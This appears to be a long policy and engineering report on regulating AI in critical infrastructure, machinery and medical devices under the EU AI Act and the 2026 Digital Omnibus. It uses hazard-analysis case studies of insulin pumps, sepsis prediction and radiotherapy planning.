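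The guidance also recommends that operators compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a generator develops a fault on one day in 1,000, and a model catches every fault but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days. Over 1,000 days, the model gives one true alarm and about ten false ones, so an operator who learns to ignore its alarms will be right about ten times out of 11.

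The agencies' guidance is weaker on engineering. Their worked example is a model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early. A power engineer would worry more about a failure that the model misses. The industry contributors were BP, five technology and cyber security companies, and unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations, which may explain why the guidance is stronger on attacks than on breakdowns. The agencies note that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. Bodies like IEEE and NERC should write AI standards that suit critical infrastructure.

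### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants supply the same grid under much stricter safety rules. The standards for their most critical software already rule out AI, and regulators are used to doubting software of any kind. At Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, designers backed up the computerised protection system with a second one that used no software, so a programming error could not disable both.

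In a joint paper of September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, the American, Canadian and British nuclear regulators classify a proposed use of AI by how serious a failure's consequences would be and how far the AI acts by itself. A tool that searches maintenance records for an engineer ranks low on both scales. An AI that shuts down the reactor would rank at the top of both, and regulators would demand the most evidence for it. For uses in between, a developer can make the use more acceptable by reducing either the consequences of failure or the AI's autonomy, for example by having the AI recommend a setting that an operator must enter.

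The regulators want developers to start from established nuclear practice, such as several independent barriers and backup equipment of different types, and to design the plant so that it stays safe when the AI fails. They acknowledge that existing nuclear standards are hard to apply to AI. The paper is not binding and sets no required failure rate for AI, but it is more useful to an engineer than most general principles because it ties the amount of evidence to the harm a failure could do.

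Since then, regulators have mostly studied AI and exchanged experience. In October 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a contractor's review of where its existing guidance might not fit AI. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation had already tested how to regulate AI on two proposed uses in a "sandbox", where regulators and developers work through a case without a formal application. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body for nuclear technology, has published advice on deploying AI in the nuclear industry and held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025. None of this work gives a plant a way to put AI into its protection system.

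Plants have begun with the least dangerous uses of AI. California's Diablo Canyon plant introduced a generative AI tool in late 2024 to search its technical documents. If the tool returns an outdated procedure, an engineer could carry out the wrong maintenance, but the plant's usual checks on maintenance work still apply.

### What the AI Act would add for a European grid operator

European grid operators also have binding rules. A 2017 EU regulation on system operation requires them to apply the single-loss rule, and a 2024 regulation covers cyber security in cross-border electricity flows. The AI Act's entry on critical infrastructure, which applies from December 2027, would add requirements for the AI itself.

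Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a model that advises control-room staff on switching to keep the grid stable would be high-risk. Its provider would have to meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including keeping records of training data and operation that NERC's standards don't require. If the grid company built the model itself, it would be the provider and would have to meet these requirements.

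A company that buys the model has its own duties as the "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. It must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the model, keep the logs for at least six months and tell its workers about the system before using it. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported as a serious incident. The Act makes some allowances for security and for the nature of the work. Infrastructure systems go on a national register instead of the public European one, and their deployers do not have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment that the Act requires for some other high-risk uses.

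The Act would do less for forecasting. The Commission's draft treats a system that forecasts grid imbalances as not high-risk, and a demand model would probably be treated the same way. The model that failed in the cold spell would then need no risk file and no evidence that its training data included enough severe winters. Even for the switching adviser, the Act sets no accuracy target, so a power engineer would still have to work out which wrong recommendations could leave the grid unable to withstand the next loss of equipment.

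## Machinery and the 2026 dispute over which law governs AI in products

In the first half of 2026, EU legislators argued over which products belonged in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the Act applies directly, and which in Section B, where AI requirements come through sector law. Manufacturers wanted AI requirements set through the product laws they already followed, while testing companies, trade unions and consumer groups wanted the AI Act to keep applying directly.

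### Twelve product laws, of which one moved

| Date | Step | Laws that would move to Section B |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | None |
| 16 December 2025 | The Commission proposes a revision of medical device law | The two on medical devices and laboratory tests |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position on the Digital Omnibus | All 12 in Section A |
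| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the member states reach agreement | Machinery only |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force | Machinery only |

The Commission has taken both sides. It first proposed postponing the high-risk requirements while leaving the two sections unchanged, and it defended the AI Act as a single framework for every industry. A month later it published a plan to revise device law. The plan's full title, on the copy filed with the Council of the EU, mentions a change to the list of laws in Annex I. The *Q&A* (2026) from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology and manufacturing companies, explains that this change would move medical devices to Section B. The association took this as proof that the Commission itself doubted the existing arrangement.

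Parliament then voted to delete Section A. The member states did not support this, and in May the negotiators agreed to remove only machinery. The European Parliament announced its approval of the deal on 16 June. The day after the May deal, the Brussels lawyer Etienne Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, listed the removal of double regulation among its results, but this is true only for machinery. For the other 11 product laws, the AI Act will still apply alongside the sector's own rules.

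### The case for keeping products under the AI Act

The most influential argument against Parliament's plan came from TÜV AI.Lab (2026), in *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits*. Five German testing companies set up TÜV AI.Lab in 2023 to turn AI rules into practical tests.

Poor training data or weak human oversight can do harm in a lift, a toy or a medical device, so TÜV AI.Lab argues that one law should deal with these problems across all products. It reviewed the 12 laws in Section A and found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of them and only partial ones in the Machinery Regulation. If the AI Act stopped applying directly, legislators would need to add AI requirements to each law separately, which Parliament's text did not oblige them to do. Even if they began at once, TÜV AI.Lab expected them to finish in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest,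 with binding requirements in the early to mid-2030s. It predicted a gap of 5 to 10 years at best, and at worst no AI requirements at all.

Several other groups objected, according to DIGITALEUROPE, which was replying to them and so is not a neutral source. The German Trade Union Confederation warned Germany's labour minister that people who work alongside machines would lose protection. Associations of European doctors and hospitals argued that the AI Act brings clarity to both device makers and users. They also signed an open letter on 7 April with BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and 29 other groups, warning of a "structural gap" in the protection of consumers, patients and fundamental rights.

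### What the count of 11 laws shows

TÜV AI.Lab counted a law as having no AI requirements if its text did not mention AI, evolving or autonomous systems, or anything comparable. This method finds rules written for AI but can miss laws that cover AI without mentioning it. By TÜV AI.Lab's own account, eight of the 12 laws don't mention software either. One of them, the Lifts Directive, still covers door software. Its rule on locked landing doors applies whether a relay or a trained model controls the lock, with or without the AI Act.

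The count therefore does not support TÜV AI.Lab's claim that AI in these products would be completely deregulated, but it does show that the 11 laws have no specific requirements for training and test data. The evidence that a trained model is safe depends heavily on such data. An assessor could still ask for this evidence under the general safety requirements, but a maker could reasonably reply that the law doesn't specifically require it.

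DIGITALEUROPE objected that the count describes the laws before the move, whereas products in Section B get their AI requirements later, when the Commission adds them to sector law. The objection is fair only if the Commission must add them. DIGITALEUROPE itself wrote that Parliament's text "empowers" the Commission to do so, which falls short of an obligation, and TÜV AI.Lab dismissed the relevant provisions as purely programmatic. Rail illustrates the danger, since it was already in Section B and its AI requirements depend on rules the Commission has yet to write.

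The predicted gap of 5 to 10 years is too long even on TÜV AI.Lab's own dates. It seems to be counted from 2026, but the AI Act's requirements for products were not due until August 2027, and legislators were about to postpone them to August 2028. If sector rules took effect between 2030 and 2035, the gap from August 2028 would be about two to seven years. It could be shorter still if the Commission used secondary legislation, a faster route that DIGITALEUROPE pointed out. TÜV AI.Lab had assumed that Parliament and the member states would have to amend each law through the full legislative procedure.

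### The case for moving them to sector law

DIGITALEUROPE first argued that a manufacturer of an industrial robot or an AI medical device has to run two separate assessments on the same product, which "cannot be merged into one". Later in the same document, it acknowledges that under Article 43(3) of the AI Act the manufacturer follows the sector's procedure and the AI requirements are part of that assessment. The manufacturer therefore follows one procedure, though it may check the same things twice.

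This argument is stronger when it concerns definitions. When a maker updates a device, it has to decide whether the update is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act and whether it is a "significant change" under device law, and the answers may differ. DIGITALEUROPE also argued that nobody can satisfy both laws on risk, because the AI Act requires makers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible while device law accepts a risk that the benefit to patients justifies. This overstates the conflict, because the AI Act also lets a provider accept any remaining risk that it judges acceptable.

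The second argument was that nobody was ready to apply the AI Act to products. In March, BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), a position paper from Germany's medical technology association, listed authorities, notified bodies with AI Act designation, and harmonised standards as missing. DIGITALEUROPE added that many of the standards in preparation would probably not give a presumption of conformity. Makers that could otherwise certify their own products would then have to pay a notified body. The concern about standards has largely proved correct, since the Commission has so far cited only one.

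But a lack of standards is a reason to postpone the requirements, as the Digital Omnibus did. It is less clear that moving products would produce standards any sooner. DIGITALEUROPE expected the sectors' own committees to adapt the general AI standards to their products, so those committees would have to wait for the general standards first. Sector committees also do not always want to write AI requirements, and CENELEC's railway committee declined to do so in 2026 when it could have.

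The third argument was cost. DIGITALEUROPE estimated that following both sets of rules would cost 2.2 million European manufacturers €31 billion over five years. It also estimated that a firm with 50 employees that builds an AI safety component into its product would pay almost €600,000 at the start and €150,000 a year after that. That is about €1.35 million over five years, so €31 billion would cover only about 23,000 such firms, or 1% of the manufacturers. Either very few firms face costs on this scale or most would pay far less. The total also overstates what moving the products would save, because DIGITALEUROPE insisted that every high-risk obligation would remain, so firms would save only the cost of the duplication.

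DIGITALEUROPE also noted that when the EU replaced its old device directives with the present regulations, certification went from 9–12 months to 12–24 months and costs rose by 260%. This is a useful warning about new requirements in general, but it hardly shows that sector law is cheaper, because the device regulations are themselves sector law.

Hacker, Kilian and Costas made an academic case for sectoral rules. Engineers might also favour such rules because a committee that knows the product can write more exact requirements. Parliament's text would have limited this advantage by specifying, to keep the sectors consistent, that the Commission's sector rules "shall not go beyond the requirements" of the AI Act. The Commission could not have used those rules to set a stricter requirement for a robot than the Act's, even if machinery engineers had found that the robot needed one.

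### What each side stood to gain

The two main opponents both had money at stake. TÜV AI.Lab's owners sell assessments, for which the AI Act creates demand, and DIGITALEUROPE's members would pay for them. DIGITALEUROPE pointed to the certifiers' interest, noting that a system which generates more work for them "is not inherently safer". In March, 48 industry associations had signed a joint letter on the Digital Omnibus.

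The other groups also have interests, though less commercial ones. Hospitals buy AI devices and are accountable for how staff use them, so they benefit when the law requires manufacturers to document a model's limits. Trade unions gain information about the machines their members work with. Neither group would bear the direct cost of compliance, so it is easier for them to ask for more requirements.

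TÜV AI.Lab was right that Parliament's text contained no firm duty to replace the AI Act's requirements, and DIGITALEUROPE was right that the standards were not ready. The final law addresses both points.

### What machinery makers have to do now

The Digital Omnibus explains the choice of machinery only by citing "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector" and the need for simpler rules. A more convincing reason is that the Machinery Regulation was the one law of the 12 that already dealt with AI. For machines whose behaviour evolves by itself and that work with varying autonomy, it requires the maker to:

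- consider the risks that the evolving behaviour creates
- keep the control system within defined limits
- record safety-related decisions and make it possible to correct the machine
- prevent uncontrolled changes to settings, including while the machine learns

TÜV AI.Lab reads these rules as leaving out models that stop learning before the machine goes on sale, which are the most common kind. If that is right, the rules leave out models built the way safety engineers recommend, since TR 5469 says that learning should stop before a safety-related model goes into use. The reading also weakens TÜV AI.Lab's case a little, because some machines with fixed models might have fallen outside the AI Act's requirements even in Section A. The AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment, and the Machinery Regulation uses the same idea of self-evolving behaviour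 to decide which AI machines need a notified body.

The Digital Omnibus now obliges the Commission to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains its health and safety requirements. The additions must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They must also reflect its technical requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity, and its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's own requirements start for other products, whereas the Commission has no such deadline for rail.

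The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which some summaries of the deal wrongly call implementing acts. A delegated act changes or supplements part of a law, and either Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) can block it, whereas an implementing act sets out how to apply a law and Parliament cannot veto it. For machinery, Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by two more. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the beginning of April 2028.

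Trade unions remain unhappy. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Ståhl and Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation describe a forklift whose AI should make it brake when somebody steps in front of it. The AI fails to recognise a colleague, the driver has to brake, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They fear that machinery will lack safeguards against such failures until August 2028.

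The AI Act would not have provided those safeguards any sooner. Machinery workers lose protection only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules. If it is late, the AI Act's requirements will not apply in the meantime, so a forklift maker will have to meet only the older machinery rules. If the Commission does what the law requires, the maker will have to build in logging, monitor how the brake performs after sale and report serious incidents.

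The unions have a stronger complaint, which Ståhl and Romani do not emphasise. The AI Act's duties on deployers, such as telling workers about a high-risk system and assigning trained people to oversee it, no longer apply to machinery that is high-risk only because it is a product or part of one. These duties are not among the articles the Commission must carry over, and they would fit badly in the Machinery Regulation, which mainly regulates manufacturers and sellers. General workplace safety law still requires employers to inform workers about the equipment they use, but has no specific rules on overseeing AI.

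Some protection of fundamental rights may also be lost. The Commission has to add "health and safety requirements", and it is unclear how much else that term allows it to include. A health and safety rule can cover a forklift camera that detects some people less reliably than others, but a rule against unequal treatment that injures nobody would be harder to include.

### What the other manufacturers got instead

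Makers of lifts, medical devices and the other products in Section A got three provisions meant to reduce duplication.

The first, Article 2(13), lets the Commission limit particular duties under the AI Act where a product's own law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. According to DIGITALEUROPE, Germany had wanted sector rules to take precedence wherever they overlapped with the AI Act. Article 2(13) is more cautious, because the Commission must first show that the sector rule is as protective and then specify which AI systems and duties the limit covers.

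The medical device regulations are the likeliest candidates. For the software that looks for bleeding in CT scans, the comparison might look like this:

| AI Act duty | Nearest rule in device law | Could the Commission limit the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risk management for the whole device | Probably for health and safety, but not for fundamental rights |
| Suitable training data | General rules on software design and performance | Probably not |
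| Accuracy | Clinical evaluation | Perhaps in part, since clinical evidence can be more demanding than a test on stored scans |
| Quality management system | Quality management system | Probably for the parts that match |

Lift makers should expect much less from Article 2(13). A law that does not mention software will rarely protect people as well as a specific rule on training data or logging. The count of 11 laws reasonably indicates how little Article 2(13) can do for most products, though it was weak evidence of deregulation.

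The Commission must adopt these delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period, so manufacturers might not know the final list until February 2028, six months before the requirements start. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must also publish guidelines on combining the AI Act's paperwork with a sector's own.

The second provision, in Article 40(2), obliges the Commission to ask CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for standards that cover the AI Act and a product law together. A lift maker could then follow one document for both. The law sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay", and the joint standards are supposed to build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited. For now, the committees could start only with quality management, the subject of EN 18286. The provision covers all of Annex I, including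 Section B, so the Commission could also use it to request the rail standards that UNIFE wants.

The third, Article 28(8), is for assessors. An organisation that wants to become a notified body under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment. This should help with the shortage of designated bodies that manufacturers fear. However, the combined procedure is available only where the product law also provides for it, so legislators may have to amend each product law before assessors can use it. Even without such amendments, a body that already works under several product laws needs only one designation under the AI Act.

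Applicants must also use a new list of codes to specify which types of AI they are competent to assess. To assess the CT software, a notified body would need one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images. An organisation that knows only medicine or only machine learning should not qualify, although this depends largely on how strictly the authorities check.

### What the Commission has done since July

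By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published a draft of either set of delegated acts. Ståhl and Romani wrote in August that the Commission had launched a proposal to amend the Machinery Regulation, but they may have meant the work that the new law requires. They asked for a timetable with milestones, which would also help manufacturers, because a company designing a machine for sale in late 2028 must decide on sensors, data and logging well before then.

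The most concrete step so far is the citation of EN 18286 in October. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers may use those written for the AI Act, and following them will count as meeting the corresponding machinery requirements. This has little legal effect for now because the Commission hasn't written those requirements yet. Ståhl and Romani similarly argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. A cautious manufacturer might still follow EN 18286 now, since the Commission has to carry over the article on quality management.

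### The medical device revision

Parliament failed to move medical devices to Section B in May, but the Commission's December 2025 proposal to do so was still before the legislators this autumn. That proposal is part of a much larger reform. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists looser classification rules for some devices, faster routes for breakthrough products, predictable timetables for notified bodies and an end to recertification every five years.

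The old arguments have returned with the revision of the EU's medical device rules (MDR/IVDR). In July DIHK (2026), the association of German chambers of commerce, complained that the AI Act makes the rules for medical software more complex and creates overlaps. In September, as EU health ministers met to discuss the revision, the association of TÜV testing companies warned that devices could be taken out of the AI Act almost unnoticed amid the wider reform (TÜV-Verband, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

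Parliament's public health committee has approved its version, which largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a final text. The member states kept devices in Section A seven months ago, so they may well resist moving them now.

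If devices do move out of Section A, Article 2(13) will no longer help their makers, because it covers only that section. The AI Act's technical requirements would apply to the devices only through device law. Patients' protection would depend on whether the revision, like the machinery provisions, obliges the Commission to write equivalent requirements by a fixed date. Meanwhile, notified bodies have to decide whether to hire AI specialists and apply for designation under a law that may soon stop applying directly to the devices they assess.

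## Hazards that domain engineers catch and AI specialists miss

A machine learning expert hired by a notified body can judge a model's test results but may not know that a glucose sensor can read low when the patient sleeps on it. Much of the case for letting engineering bodies write the rules is that they have this kind of knowledge.

Domain engineers start from the ways people get hurt and work back to the component that could cause the injury, while general AI evaluators give a model inputs and score its outputs. The claim is that engineers who work back from the injury find hazards that no score would reveal. The claim is about where the search starts, not how careful anyone is, and plenty of people use both approaches.

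*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) describes a similar split in research on diagnostic AI. Some researchers try to show that the AI has properties such as robustness, while others assess the risks of the whole system and derive requirements from them. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025), people who build machine learning products seldom try to anticipate hazards. Red teams do look for weaknesses by staging attacks, but in *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute criticises those testing generative AI for attacking the model instead of the system and for not connecting their findings to real-world harm.

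The institute's alternative builds on system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that researchers now often apply to AI. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and asks how each command could be unsafe. A command can be unsafe even when nothing has broken, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI may work exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

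### An insulin system, starting from the patient

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin reads glucose every five minutes, a program chooses the dose, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube. The target glucose range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Too much insulin can cause a seizure, a coma or death, and too little can also kill, usually more slowly. Suppose a maker replaces the conventional dosing program with a trained model that forecasts glucose.

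An engineer using STPA would take the command "deliver insulin" and ask what happens if the pump withholds insulin, gives the wrong amount, gives it at the wrong time or keeps delivering it for too long.

An insulin pump controlled by a model might withhold insulin because the patient is lying on the glucose sensor. Pressure on the sensor lowers the reading, so the model cuts the insulin, which would be correct if the reading were accurate. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a case report on a child, describes this happening repeatedly. The child's glucose often rose too high afterwards, and the caregiver sometimes had to step in.

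The pump might also send insulin that never reaches the patient. A tube can kink or clog. Users commonly replace it every three days, but it can fail sooner, as *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes. Glucose then rises and the model orders more insulin, which may increase the pressure behind the blockage, according to *Advancements in Insulin Pumps*. The model may also count the undelivered insulin as if it were in the patient's body.

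Insulin takes hours to act fully. If glucose is 250 and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40, the model gives 3.5 units to bring it down to 110. Half an hour later, most of that insulin has yet to act and the sensor reads 240. A model that did not account for the first dose would give another 3.25 units. Together, the two doses would lower glucose by 270, more than the patient's starting level. A safe program therefore subtracts insulin that is still active from each new dose.

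Finally, the engineer has to decide what the pump should do if the model stops. Without insulin, the patient's glucose will rise, but repeating the model's last command could deliver a large dose indefinitely. In the trial described in *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, a pump that lost the sensor's readings returned within 30 minutes to a preprogrammed rate chosen for that patient.

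### The same system, starting from the model

An AI specialist would probably start with the size of the forecast errors. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, show that this can be misleading. They trained two neural networks on six weeks of one patient's data. The typical error in predicting glucose half an hour ahead was 21.4 mg/dL for one network and 21.7 for the other, so a buyer who compared only errors would choose the first.

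The network with the smaller error had learned that insulin raises glucose. People take insulin when they eat, and food raises their glucose, so the two rise together in the data. The researchers then used each network to suggest extra insulin doses in simulations of five periods after meals. The network with the smaller error never suggested any, and glucose was in the target range 60.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the other network. The experiment was tiny, but larger tests have since found the same fault.

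*From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) tested glucose forecasting models on patients from four clinical trials and on simulated patients. When the background insulin was changed in the simulator, several models predicted that glucose would move in the wrong direction in more than 90% of cases. The models were also worse at warning of low glucose just after a dose, when a warning is especially useful. With a target of two false alarms a day, they caught 49.5% of the low-glucose episodes that began within half an hour of a dose and 67.6% of the others.

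The simple model DLinear scored highest for warnings after a dose in two of the four trials, although its glucose forecast cannot respond to insulin. It might make a good alarm but would be useless for choosing a dose. Testers can discover this only if they first ask what the forecast is for.

Some hazards would remain hidden even then, because tests on stored data usually treat the sensor's readings as true. Namazi and Shakeri count three consecutive readings below 70 as a real episode of low glucose. If a patient lay on the sensor long enough to produce three false low readings, they would count as an episode, and a model that forecast it would be scored as correct. A blocked tube is just as hard to spot, because the pump's log may show the insulin as delivered.

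### What Articles 9 to 15 would turn up

The medical device rules would already require the maker to look for these hazards. We can test what the AI Act adds by asking which of them a conscientious reader would find if that reader knew machine learning, had never seen an insulin pump and worked only from Articles 9 to 15.

| Hazard | Where the Act points towards it | What the reader would still need to know |
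|---|---|---|
| The model works less well for young children | Articles 9 and 10, on vulnerable groups and representative data | Very little |
| Users trust the model too much | Article 14, on overreliance | Very little |
| The model stops | Articles 14 and 15, on stopping safely and backup plans | Stopping the insulin is dangerous |
| The sensor reads low under pressure | Article 15, on faults in the surroundings | Sleeping on the sensor causes it, and the reading looks plausible |
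| The tube is blocked | Article 15 again | The pump may record insulin that never arrived |
| Doses build up | Only the general duty in Article 9 | Insulin acts for hours |

The reader would find the first two hazards without help, and they matter. In Namazi and Shakeri's tests, one neural network warned of 88.6% of low-glucose episodes in patients aged 14 to 71 but only 49.5% in children under six, even when trained separately for each group. An engineer who thinks mainly about pumps and tubes could overlook this difference between age groups.

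The Act gives readers a reason to ask about the next three hazards but doesn't give the answers. The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires resilience to faults "within the system or the environment in which the system operates". This covers a squashed sensor, but only someone who knows that sensors can get squashed would test for it. The Commission's *Article 14* page mentions a stop button that halts the system in a safe state, but the maker has to work out what a safe state is.

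The European Commission's *Article 9* page shows that the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the AI system's design or through technical information. A software supplier might also try to use this limit to leave the blocked tube out of its risk file, arguing that tubes are the pump maker's problem. This would be a poor argument, because software can notice that glucose is rising despite the insulin and raise an alarm. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* discusses ways to detect such faults.

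Much of the knowledge that AI specialists lack has been published. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers automated insulin delivery and divides hazards into those related to the patient, the device and its use. It makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss the subject with the agency.

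### Six kinds of hazard

The hazards that engineers find by working back from an injury are similar across industries.

| Kind of hazard | In the insulin system | In another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Physical failure | A sleeping patient presses on the sensor | Snow hides a torn cable from the camera under a train |
| Safeguards that share a fault | The alarm and the dosing model use one sensor | A reactor's AI controller also supplies the alarm |
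| Unsafe state after shutdown | The pump stops and the patient gets no insulin | A surgical robot halts at a critical point |
| Rare operating mode | The user has just replaced the sensor | A severe cold spell defeats a demand forecast |
| Maintenance | A tube stays in for too long | A plant tests its relief valves less often because it trusts a model |
| Lost skill | A parent has to work out a dose by hand | Control-room staff have to run the grid without the AI |

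Shared faults are especially hard to find by testing parts separately. Suppose a glucose sensor drifts until it shows twice the true value. At a true level of 90 it shows 180, so the model may add insulin. An alarm set at 70 does not sound until the true level has fallen to 35. The model and the alarm would both pass their own tests, because each responds correctly to the number it receives. A process engineer would not count the alarm as a separate layer of protection, because both depend on the same sensor. One remedy is to fit a second sensor, which *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* lists for several sensor problems.

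Skill loss takes years to appear, so a test before sale can't measure it. The caregiver in the case report had largely moved from giving insulin to supervising the system. A teenager who has used such a system since age five may never have calculated a dose. RAPS reported that the FDA's draft guidance warned of complacency and the loss of skills, which RSSB's human-factors principles are also meant to prevent among railway staff.

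### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within hours or days. In 2018 Epic, an American company that makes hospital record software, released a model to warn staff of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

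Its AUROC was 0.63. The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests.

One likely reason for the poor results was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order adds little, even though including the order can improve the model's score. Someone who has worked on a ward is more likely to notice this than someone who has only seen the data.

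Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed its use in 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own figures, and beat the first version at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

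The new version still creates a lot of work. At a setting that caught 60% of the sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The alert level that caught 60% of cases varied from hospital to hospital, from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its nurses far too many alerts.

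The study's accuracy figures also exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis patients, depending on the site, who met the criteria for sepsis before they had a blood count. During a patient's first hour, the model gives no reliable score without one. At the University of Michigan, where 30% of sepsis patients were excluded, the model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis cases. A faster blood test might have helped the excluded patients, but a better model would not have unless it could work without a blood count.

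The sepsis model, often cited as a failure of AI evaluation, only partly supports the case for hazard analysis. Outsiders found the first version's flaws as soon as they ran ordinary accuracy tests on their own patients. Knowledge of how hospitals work did matter in deciding what to measure, such as whether an alert came before the doctor had acted. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

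### Radiotherapy plans that meet the wrong goals

Radiotherapy provides more direct evidence. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) examines a prototype AI system that outlines a patient's organs on a CT scan and plans the radiation. A user first enters the dose and the margin, an extra band around the target that allows for movement. Earlier hazard analyses had identified wrong entries and inadequate review of automated plans as serious risks.

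The researchers had the system plan treatments for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered a wrong dose or margin for five. In four of those cases, the margin was 3 mm instead of the hospital's 4 mm behind the prostate and 6 mm elsewhere. The AI met its dose goals for the region it was given, so a test that compared its plans with its instructions would have passed them all. But when the researchers measured the dose to the correct region around the prostate, the minimum dose to 98% of it was typically 56.2 gray, below the required 57.

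Five physicists then reviewed the plans, as they would before a real treatment. Two never checked the margins. The other three caught all four wrong margins but accepted only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct ones. Clearer labels and an extra outline for comparison did not help. The developers are now changing the entry form to fill in each hospital's standard margins and warn users who change them. The study was small and all five reviewers worked at one institution, but it shows that a human check can fail even when the reviewers are qualified and looking for errors.

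In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (2025), Foote, McClatchy and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital used STPA on a highly automated system that adjusts the radiation plan at each session. They identified 119 commands and 496 ways in which these could be unsafe. Existing checks were not designed to catch, or were unlikely to catch, 239 of them. Most came from interactions between staff and the system rather than from system failures, and the most common causes were forgetting a step, rushing and poor training. In one example, a therapist doesn't know where to enter the patient's setup information, so it never reaches the treatment system, an error that no test of the planning software would find.

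These 496 entries are possibilities the team thought of, not accidents, and most of the hazards they could lead to were delays or workflow disruption. The team could not measure whether its new precautions reduced errors. Hazard analysis can also miss failures. Foote and colleagues cite a clinic that compared an earlier analysis of the same type of machine with a year of reported incidents and found several unanticipated failures.

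None of these studies compared how many dangers a hazard team and a model-testing team found in the same system. Hagiwara and colleagues, for example, used STPA to identify dangers such as doctors relying too heavily on a diagnosis, but deliberately left out poor data and faults in the algorithm. The studies provide good evidence that hazard analysis finds dangers outside the model, but they can't show how many of those a thoughtful model tester would have missed.

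### Can AI specialists learn hazard analysis?

An AI specialist could reply that hazard analysis can be learned like any other skill, and that Article 9 already requires providers to look for "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

The first part of this reply is largely right. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) found that the main steps of STPA carry over to AI systems with a few adaptations, and offers a guideline for using it. Model builders are also learning from the insulin problem. *Interventional Flow Matching* (2026) describes a forecasting model that is penalised in training unless its forecasts show insulin lowering glucose and carbohydrates raising it, within plausible limits. *PMB-NN* (2026) tests whether adding insulin to the input ever raises the forecast. Namazi and Shakeri, who exposed the problem across many models, work in computer science and data science departments.

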